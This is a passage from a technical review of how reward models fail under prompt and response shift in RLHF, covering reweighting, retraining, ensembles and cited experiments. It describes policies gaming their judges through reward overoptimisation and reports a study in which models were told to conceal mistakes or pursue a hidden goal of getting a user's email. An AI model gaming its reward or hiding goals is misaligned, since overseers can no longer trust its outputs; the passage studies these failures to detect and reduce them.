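The policy scored 54.1 before training. The Llama-based reward models had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine reward models in the first row raised it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, although their benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points. The benchmark could therefore identify very poor reward models but not the best one for training. The Skywork-only models also lagged in reinforcement learning. The paper describes them, too, as strong in best-of-n, but they scored lower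 there than eight of the nine models in the first row.

Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" if its starting model comes from the same lineage as the policy. The term usually describes the source of the responses. The difference matters here because one Llama-based reward model had the same training data and settings as two Tulu-based ones, yet the policy scored 56.4 after training with the Llama-based model, and 59.5 and 60.3 with the others. Since the judges were trained on the same prompts and responses, a larger prompt shift or response shift can't explain the initial gap. The two kinds of judge may instead score the new answers that appear during training differently. Best-of-16 moves the distribution by only 1.8 nats, which may be too little to reveal the problem.

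The Skywork comparison doesn't separate the two shifts either. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in reinforcement learning. But the Skywork collection also has different responses and labels and fewer pairs, while the Tulu collection includes answers from the starting policy. A cleaner test would be to train one reward model on the Tulu prompts with answers only from other models, and another on the Skywork prompts with answers from the policy.

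The size of these effects is uncertain because the comparison included only three Llama-based and two Skywork-only models, though the gap for Llama-based models persisted with a weaker KL penalty. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

### Errors that do no harm

Some of a judge's errors have little effect on training, and a few can help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning that most developers use. In their simplest case, each answer has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

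$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score from the judge. An answer that scores below average loses ground. If two bad answers both score below average, it usually doesn't matter which of them the judge ranks higher.

Errors on very rare answers also matter little at first, because an answer's logit changes at a rate proportional to $\pi(y)$. This protection can weaken as training makes those answers more common. If 1% of answers score 3 points above the rest, their logits rise at a rate of 0.03. Once they make up 20%, the rate is 0.48, or 16 times as high. In the theorem, the probability below which an answer is safely rare shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Best-of-n offers no such protection, because it selects a rare, high-scoring answer as soon as one appears among the drafts.

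A judge's error can help training if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy initially gives the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. With correct rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 260 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy can keep giving the mediocre answer for a long time. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit rises.

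The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect. The model had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both.

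Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust the accuracy measure for reward models. Their version does not penalise a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model to measure true quality. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help.

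## Remedies through training data

A judge's training data and its later inputs both have distributions of the form $p(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, so a developer can update one factor of the training distribution without the other. Collecting fresh answers to old prompts updates $\pi(y \mid x)$ but not $p(x)$. For example, a cooking site could label its new chatbot's answers to last year's questions every week, but if users have only just begun to ask about food allergies, its judge would still have no examples on that topic.

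| Change to the training data | Prompts | Responses | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to old prompts | Old | New | Yes |
| Old pairs with new weights | Old | Old, in new proportions | No |
| Unlabelled examples of new inputs | Old or new | New | No |
| New prompts, answered by the current model | New | New | Yes |

### Sampling, labelling and retraining

The most direct remedy for response shift is to keep retraining the reward model on answers from the current policy. In each round, the developer samples pairs of answers, asks annotators to choose the better one in each pair, retrains the reward model, and trains the policy again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2022. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the aim was to fix the reward model's poor calibration on high-scoring answers, where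 it had too little data.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the loop with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances, as long as each round restarted the policy from the original model.

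They compared three training sets for the reward model: only the latest comparisons, all comparisons so far, and a sample from all rounds that kept the set at its original size. Using all comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the last round that set had four times as much data, so part of its lead may come from size alone. The two smaller sets are better evidence that fresh answers help, because they prevented the collapse while being no larger than the first round's set. Singh and colleagues' LLM judges also gained about 4 points from retraining on newer author models.

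The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. In every round, the mismatch between proxy and gold rewards grew again once the policy moved far from the answers in the training data. Retraining the judge also didn't fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers.

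Some judges may not need another round. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the true correctness of all 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in each training run, none of which were in the judge's calibration data. The judge's AUROC on these answers was 0.956, and the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This check took little work because the questions had an answer key. Without a key, a developer could label a few hundred of the policy's current answers before deciding whether to run a full round.

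### Why fresh comparisons carry more information

Suppose annotators prefer medical answers that cite a source, but the policy cites one in only 1% of its answers. A pair of answers is informative about citations only if exactly one of them cites a source. This is true of about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so collecting 1,000 informative comparisons takes about 50,500 labels. If a round of training raises the citation rate to 20%, then 32% of pairs are informative, and the next 1,000 informative comparisons take only 3,125 labels.

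Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem about DPO. They describe each response by a list of features and write $V(\pi)$ for the covariance of those features under policy $\pi$. The coverage constant of a policy is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. In words, no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the ideal policy as under the one that supplies the data. If the ideal policy cited sources half the time, $C$ would be 0.25/0.0099, or about 25, at the start and 0.25/0.16, or about 1.6, after the first round.

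Let $R$ be the initial distance from the ideal parameters, $\varepsilon$ the error that the developer will accept, and $C$ the worst coverage constant within distance $R$. Up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

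The offline figure is a worst case for any method that samples only from the starting policy. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give a million offline comparisons and about 39,000 on-policy ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they give 100 million and 250,000. The first on-policy batch still needs roughly $C$ comparisons, so a poor starting policy requires many comparisons even with fresh sampling.

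The proof assumes a simple class of policies, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a fixed distribution of prompts, so it offers no guarantee under prompt shift. It also concerns a policy trained with DPO. Such a policy implies a reward model, but the theorem doesn't establish the same rates for a separate judge.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes over a fixed set of comparisons raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three on-policy rounds, which used fresh answers from the model being trained, raised it from the same starting point to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. The same fixed reward model labelled all the comparisons, so the result shows that fresh answers help a learner when its labeller can still judge them.

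### When the labels are the weak point

Human labellers are expensive, and their labels may get worse as the answers improve. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite Llama 2 as proposing to collect preferences in rounds, and object to the time and resources this takes. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) say that repeated collection is often intractable for human annotators. Both papers raise these objections to motivate their methods, rather than as experimental findings.

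The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data. Annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, and their standards may drift over time. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels for the first problem, and calibration tasks and periodic audits for the second.

More labels can average out random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose annotators guess on 40% of pairs and choose correctly on the rest. They pick the better answer 80% of the time, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the pair correctly. If 70% of annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer, the reward model learns to score that answer higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A million labels would only make that estimate more precise. The policy would then write more such answers, and the next round of labelling would collect more of the same mistakes.

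Zhou and colleagues found that language models miss more mistakes when a stronger model wrote the solution. If people have the same difficulty, the loop will require experts, or tools that check facts and run code, when the policy becomes most capable. A developer could use a language model as the labeller, but that model would also be a judge under response shift. Kim and colleagues note that the learned preferences converge to those of whoever supplies the labels, including their errors.

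### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for response shift without any new answers or labels. They first explain why more old data can't solve the problem, which a small invented example illustrates.

A chatbot writes short, medium and long answers. A reward model can learn only one number, $\theta$, the reward for each step up in length. Annotators compare answers one step apart, choosing medium over short 90% of the time and medium over long 80% of the time.

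| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Current policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Under the first policy, short-medium pairs are six times as common as medium-long pairs (0.6 × 0.3 against 0.3 × 0.1), so the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons ((6 × 0.9 + 0.2)/7). The best fit has $\sigma(\theta) = 0.8$, so $\theta$ is 1.39. Under the current policy, medium-long pairs are six times as common as short-medium pairs, the longer answer wins 30% of comparisons, and the best $\theta$ is −0.85.

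However many more pairs the developer labelled from the first policy, the fit would still give 80%. On the current policy's pairs, the old fit agrees with annotators 30% of the time, and its average loss is 1.19, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip and 0.61 for the best fit.

In general, let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that best fit unlimited pairs from the first policy $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ those that best fit pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. By the definition of $\theta^*$,

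$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are normally equal only at the first training step. After that, ordinary training produces an estimate that approaches $\theta^\circ$ as the data grow, but the policy needs $\theta^*$. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*. Because the policy's updates depend on the reward model, the updates generally become inconsistent too.

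The gap exists because the reward model is too simple. A model with a separate score for each length could score medium answers 2.20 above short ones and 1.39 above long ones, which would fit both policies' pairs. Large networks are far more flexible than a model with a single parameter, but the argument still applies to them if they can't fit human preferences everywhere.

The correction that Ackermann and colleagues propose, *importance weighting*, multiplies the loss on each old pair by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The prompt and annotator terms cancel, which leaves

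$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}.$$

In the example, a medium-long pair gets a weight of (0.3/0.3) × (0.6/0.1) = 6, and a short-medium pair gets 1/6. These weights change the proportion of medium-long pairs from 1/7 to 6/7 and that of short-medium pairs from 6/7 to 1/7, so the old comparisons now give the right value of −0.85.

The prompt term $p(x)$ cancels because the method assumes that the prompts haven't changed. If they have, the correct weight also includes the factor $p'(x)/p(x)$. A developer could estimate that factor by training a classifier on equal numbers of old and new prompts. If the classifier gives a prompt a 75% chance of being new, the factor is 3. But reweighting can't help with a subject that has no old prompts.

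Rare responses cause a similar difficulty. If the first policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, a dataset of 100,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of containing one. The theory still applies, because a language model gives every response some probability, but the dataset may contain no answers of that kind to reweight.

The paper's error bound shows the price of large weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reweighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

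$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + WB\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the largest possible weight, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the reward model could fit random noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Both terms therefore go to zero with enough data, which the ordinary estimate can't guarantee. But if $W$ is 6 times larger, keeping the second term the same requires 36 times as many pairs.

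Real weights can be much larger than 6, because they multiply over tokens. If training makes every token in two 100-token answers 5% more likely, the pair's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,300. In a set of 10,000 pairs whose other weights are near 1, that pair would outweigh all the others combined.

### Does the reweighting explain the results?

In practice, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model after every 100,000 policy samples. They also move the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy. A gold reward model supplies the labels and measures how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers. The table gives these win rates in percent.

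| Task and policy | DPO | Standard RL | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

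With three stages, the method beat standard reinforcement learning by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 points on chat. Only the first row of results is an average over several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and verdicts for summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra stages increased the running time by 19%.

The weights probably did not cause most of these gains. The researchers capped the ratios at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001 to keep the training stable. Since $10^{0.001}$ is about 1.002, no pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight, and a pair that had become $10^{43}$ times less common would lose only about 9%. The reweighted reward model therefore trained on almost the same data as the original.

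A single-run comparison on summaries supports the same conclusion. Standard training scored 59.6%, and moving only the KL reference raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The remaining gain may come from the weights, or from replacing the reward model with a newly trained one that has different accidental errors. Retraining with every weight equal to 1 would distinguish between these explanations, but the ablations don't include it. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend.

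Moving the KL reference risks weakening the penalty. Kim and colleagues show that if each round fully optimises the same reward with a penalty on distance from the previous policy, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{K\hat r/\lambda}$, as if the penalty were $K$ times weaker. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 1$, one round raised the share of flawed answers from 1% to 17%. Three rounds would raise it to 99%. However, a weaker penalty doesn't fully explain the results of Ackermann and colleagues, because weakening the penalty in standard training improved results but didn't match their method.

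The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. The researchers used the weights there without flattening them. Standard training stalled, while three stages of corrected training came close to the best policy.

### Learning from unlabelled answers

Unlabelled answers from the new distribution are easy to collect, and two methods use them alongside old labelled pairs. In Wu and Choudhury's DIAL, a reward layer and a second layer, the critic, share one language model. The reward layer learns from the old pairs as usual. The critic learns to score old examples higher than new ones, and the language model learns internal vectors that make this difference as small as possible.

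A penalty on steep changes in the critic's output makes the difference approximate the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. If all the old vectors were at 0 and all the new ones at 3, the distance would be 3, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. The paper proves that

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on old data} + \tfrac{1}{2}K W_1,$$

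where $W_1$ is the distance and $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change. With an old error of 20%, $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.3, the new error is at most 35%.

A small distance between the learned vectors doesn't ensure that good new answers end up near good old ones. The critic compares whole collections, so the distance could be just as small if bad new answers landed on good old ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this with the example of an odd-one-out task. If every training example has one vegetable among fruits, the model may learn to reject fruit, which is wrong when there is one fruit among vegetables.

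They tested DIAL on Gemma-2B. The last column of the table shows what a reward model achieved with labels from the new data.

| Old data and new data | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to ordinary Reddit posts, accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full set, accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
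| Essay fragments to whole essays, rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as new labels on translated text but recovered only 14% of the gap on whole essays, where a simpler method did slightly better (0.562). Alignment of this kind therefore seems more useful when the new data have similar content in a different form.

The language test translated both the questions and the answers. This resembles the prompt shift that occurs when a chatbot gains Korean users, although real Korean answers would differ from translations. Another experiment tested response shift by training a policy to decide which harmful-sounding requests to refuse. After each pass, the researchers adapted the reward model to the policy's latest unlabelled responses. The policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model. The experiment covered only one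 narrow task, in which the correct response was either to comply or to refuse.

MetaRM, the method of Dou and colleagues, starts from the observation that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different answers as the policy changes. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy, without labelling them.
2. Temporarily change the reward model's parameters in the direction that widens the gaps between these answers' scores.
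3. Compute the ordinary loss on old labelled pairs with the changed parameters.
4. Apply the resulting update to the original parameters.

The measure of spread in the second step, for $k$ answers $s_1,\dots,s_k$ to a prompt, is

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)|\big).$$

The procedure favours ways of fitting the old labels that also separate the new answers. But it uses the absolute value of the gap between scores, so widening the gap counts as progress even if the wrong answer is ahead. Similar scores may also be correct, when the answers themselves are alike. On harmlessness data, the researchers' measure of similarity between answers rose from 0.07 before standard reinforcement learning to 0.47 after it.

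When GPT-4 compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy with the starting model, the policy's share of wins rose over several rounds and then fell. On helpfulness prompts, it was 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% in rounds one to four. On summaries, it peaked at 78% in round four and fell to 72% in round five. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is up to 5 points, but human judges saw the same late decline.

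In its best round, MetaRM beat standard reinforcement learning in 65% of helpfulness comparisons and lost in 5%. Some of that advantage may come from the extra rounds of training. When the prompts came from data sets outside the reward model's training distribution, MetaRM won 39% and lost 18% on helpfulness, and won 40% and lost 26% on harmlessness. MetaRM therefore helped under both kinds of shift. But the paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on either kind of shifted data, so it can't show whether the wider score gaps favored the better responses.

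### Collecting new prompts

Developers can counter prompt shift by training the judge on a broader set of prompts, just as they can counter response shift with fresh answers. The simplest source is recent traffic. If a developer labels users' latest questions together with the deployed model's answers, both the prompts and the answers in the training data move closer to current use. A random sample of traffic contains few rare cases, though. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one, so developers of safety classifiers have to search for harmful prompts or generate them.

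With a fixed labelling budget, adding prompts usually helps more than adding comparisons on the same prompts. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a sample of $n$ groups with $k$ members each as $nk/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If the correlation between comparisons on one prompt is 0.5, ten comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones, while one comparison on each of 10,000 prompts gives the full 10,000. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to training a reward model.

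Experiments have found smaller benefits than this suggests. Wolf and colleagues compared training samples that could repeat prompts with samples that used each prompt once. Avoiding repeats gave a slight advantage between 100 and 250 nats. But all the prompts came from the same collection, so the comparison tested the effect of repetition, not of new subjects.

When researchers added new kinds of prompt, the benefit was often narrow. Training on long prompts fixed the Gemini probes' failure on long attacks but helped much less with other unfamiliar attacks. Training Hopkins and colleagues' detectors on more types of lie didn't close the gap. Adding prompts can even do harm if the judge doesn't use them, as happened when Mao and colleagues added instructions that reversed the correct preference.

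A developer can test whether more varied training data will help by holding out one subject and adding the others one at a time. If the judge's accuracy on the held-out subject keeps rising, a broader collection will probably help with unanticipated subjects too. If accuracy rises only when the developer adds the held-out subject, the training set needs examples of each subject users are likely to ask about.

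Theoretical work gives some guidance on which prompts to choose. A second algorithm by Kim and colleagues takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a design fixed in advance. The design selects prompts and responses together so that the data vary enough in every direction of the feature space. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons depends on the number of features instead of the coverage constant. But the design needs a known list of prompts and fixed features, so it can't prepare a judge for subjects missing from the list.

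If the developer can't label examples from the new subject, it may help to limit how far training moves the judge from its pretrained state. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model, with a penalty on changes to their internal representations, and tested them on different preferences. A moderate penalty worked best. One 100 times as strong could leave the reward model too little freedom to learn the original task.

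### When off-policy data generalised better

On-policy answers match the current model, but training on them may not produce a skill that carries over to new situations. In a 2026 forum post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe an experiment on self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit false answers. Each training dialogue contains a factual question, an answer, and a follow-up asking whether the answer was a lie. The off-policy version used wrong options that GPT-4.1 never chose in ten attempts, while the on-policy version used GPT-4.1's own mistakes on the same questions.

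The on-policy version did well on its own kind of data but transferred poorly. In one test, a system prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The off-policy model's confession rate was 48 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while the on-policy model's was only 5 points higher, the same as without training. The two models differed more when they acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. The off-policy model scored close to the maximum for admitting the goal when asked.

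Off-policy training also damaged the model's factual accuracy. On questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the off-policy model was wrong 48% of the time and the on-policy model 11%. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, so it is unclear how much on-policy training reduced accuracy.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations and found support for neither. The first was that the model gives its own mistakes too much probability to learn from confessing them, but on-policy training worked about equally well on mistakes that made up 13% of the model's sampled answers and on those that made up 65%. The second was that on-policy training teaches the model to reject only its own answers, but both models rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere.

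The experiment used one model and mostly one random seed, and the model reported on itself instead of judging another model's responses. The result is still a reason not to assume that on-policy data are always better. The tests that favoured off-policy training changed the situation, which is closer to prompt shift, and training on answers from the model being judged doesn't guarantee accuracy there. A developer who expects new situations could train two judges on the same questions, one with the current model's answers and the other with answers from other sources, and compare them on situations absent from training.

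## Ensembles, uncertainty estimates and handing cases to a stronger judge

Some of a judge's errors will remain no matter how much new training data is added. Developers can try to catch these errors while the judge is in use by comparing several judges, measuring how unfamiliar an input is, or sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge. Most of these methods rely on a warning sign, such as disagreement or low confidence, but after a shift a judge can be wrong without showing one.

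### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a group of judges that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ reward models into one:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

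The last rule subtracts a constant $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores. In this invented example, three reward models score three answers to the same question, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off topic | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.29 |
| Contains an invented quotation | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

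Only one member overrates the off-topic answer, but by enough that the mean ranks it above the correct one. The other two rules rank the correct answer higher. All three members overrate the invented quotation by about the same amount, so there is little disagreement to penalise and every rule ranks it first.

Each reward model in an ensemble can add any constant to all its scores on a prompt. These constants cancel when we compare the mean scores of answers to the same prompt. But if one member's constant on legal questions is −5, its score will nearly always be the lowest, so the worst-case score will rarely depend on the other members. Different constants also distort the variance penalty, by an amount that varies from answer to answer.

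Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, counter this by adding a small multiple of $\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. The added term constrains the constants on training prompts, but not necessarily on new kinds of question. The mean is therefore the safest of the three rules under prompt shift, at least for choosing among answers to one prompt.

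### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree on about that share of examples.

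With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 drafts, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. These percentages are hard to interpret because reward scales have no natural zero, so the shapes of the curves are more informative. The gold score never declined under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, but it did decline under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

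In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest with no visible loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final quality considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

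The researchers then built ensembles of five, used them to choose among draft summaries, and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90.0% |

Reward models from the same pretraining run start fine-tuning with the same internal representation of text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When one model picked a summary, others from the same run also overrated it, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Each run's pretraining seed also determined which sample of the text corpus its models learned from.

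A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these wins, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, also favoured ensembles, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning runs.

Some errors persisted even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. In the helpfulness task, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected training answers, but in about 50% of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but that all the members can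 extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

Both studies mainly tested response shift, because most of the prompts used for optimisation came from the same collections as the reward models' training prompts. The factual accuracy task was closer to joint shift, since its reward models learned from a general data set on whether one sentence follows from another and then scored news summaries. Ensembles helped less on this task. The researchers think this is because every member rewarded very short summaries, so the result doesn't show how well ensembles work when only the questions are new.

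### What disagreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these surviving errors mathematically. They write each judge's score as the true quality of the response, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

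$$v = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

Averaging $J$ judges whose errors have pairwise correlation $\rho$ gives the same variance as averaging $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises this above 2. In one test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

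The expected disagreement among the judges, measured as the variance of their scores, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

if they have the same offset. As the correlation rises, the mean becomes less reliable while the judges disagree less. Scores alone can't reveal the shared part of the error. If three judges give an answer about 2, its quality may be 2 and their errors small, or its quality may be −1 and each judge about 3 points too generous. Both cases produce the same scores, so any statistic computed from them is the same too.

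Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose a developer picks the answer with the highest mean score from $K$ drafts. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected loss in quality compared with the best draft is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The prompt offset cancels out of this limit. With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 16 drafts, the limit is 4.7 points for one judge, 3.6 for five, and 3.3 for infinitely many.

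The condition on large errors matters. Suppose a judge overrates 1% of answers by 10 points and makes no other errors. The expected largest error among 100 drafts is then more than 6 points, because there is a 63% chance that at least one draft is overrated. The variance is only about 1, which would limit the expected largest error to 3 points if the condition held, so a developer who measured only the variance would have a false guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the errors stay well behaved as the search continues, so it doesn't cover a policy that keeps changing in response to the judges.

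To estimate the error that judges share, developers need outside evidence, such as known answers. A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute, because its mistakes look the same as an error shared by all the other judges. Two reference measures with unrelated errors would solve this, but it is hard to guarantee that errors are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

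In the main experiment, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems, and five judges chose among them. Picking by mean score gave a correct solution on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for a perfect judge. Five other rules, including the worst-case and variance-penalised ones, scored between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none differed reliably from the mean. The five judges together did 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge.

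The researchers also derived a version of the guarantee that uses measured data and doesn't assume normally distributed errors. With 80 pairs of solutions, its limit was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. The result also applies only to the task and author model that supplied the measurements, so a developer would have to repeat the work after either kind of shift.

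### Merging an ensemble into one model

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single model. They copy certain layers of a language model eight times, train the copies as "experts", and average the experts' weights into one ordinary reward model. One expert takes part in every judgment and has a fixed 75% share of the average. A short calibration step sets the shares of the others.

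During reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four. The gold scores still fell after their peak but ended well above those from an ordinary reward model. The accuracy results are weaker evidence. On helpfulness pairs, the best merged model scored 57.6%, the mean of an ensemble 55.0%, and the ordinary reward model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing.

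All eight experts start from the same copy of a language model, so they resemble an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds more than one with different pretraining seeds. Merging the experts also removes any disagreement that a developer could use as a warning. The experiments cover response shift through reinforcement learning, but not new kinds of question.

### Uncertainty from a single judge

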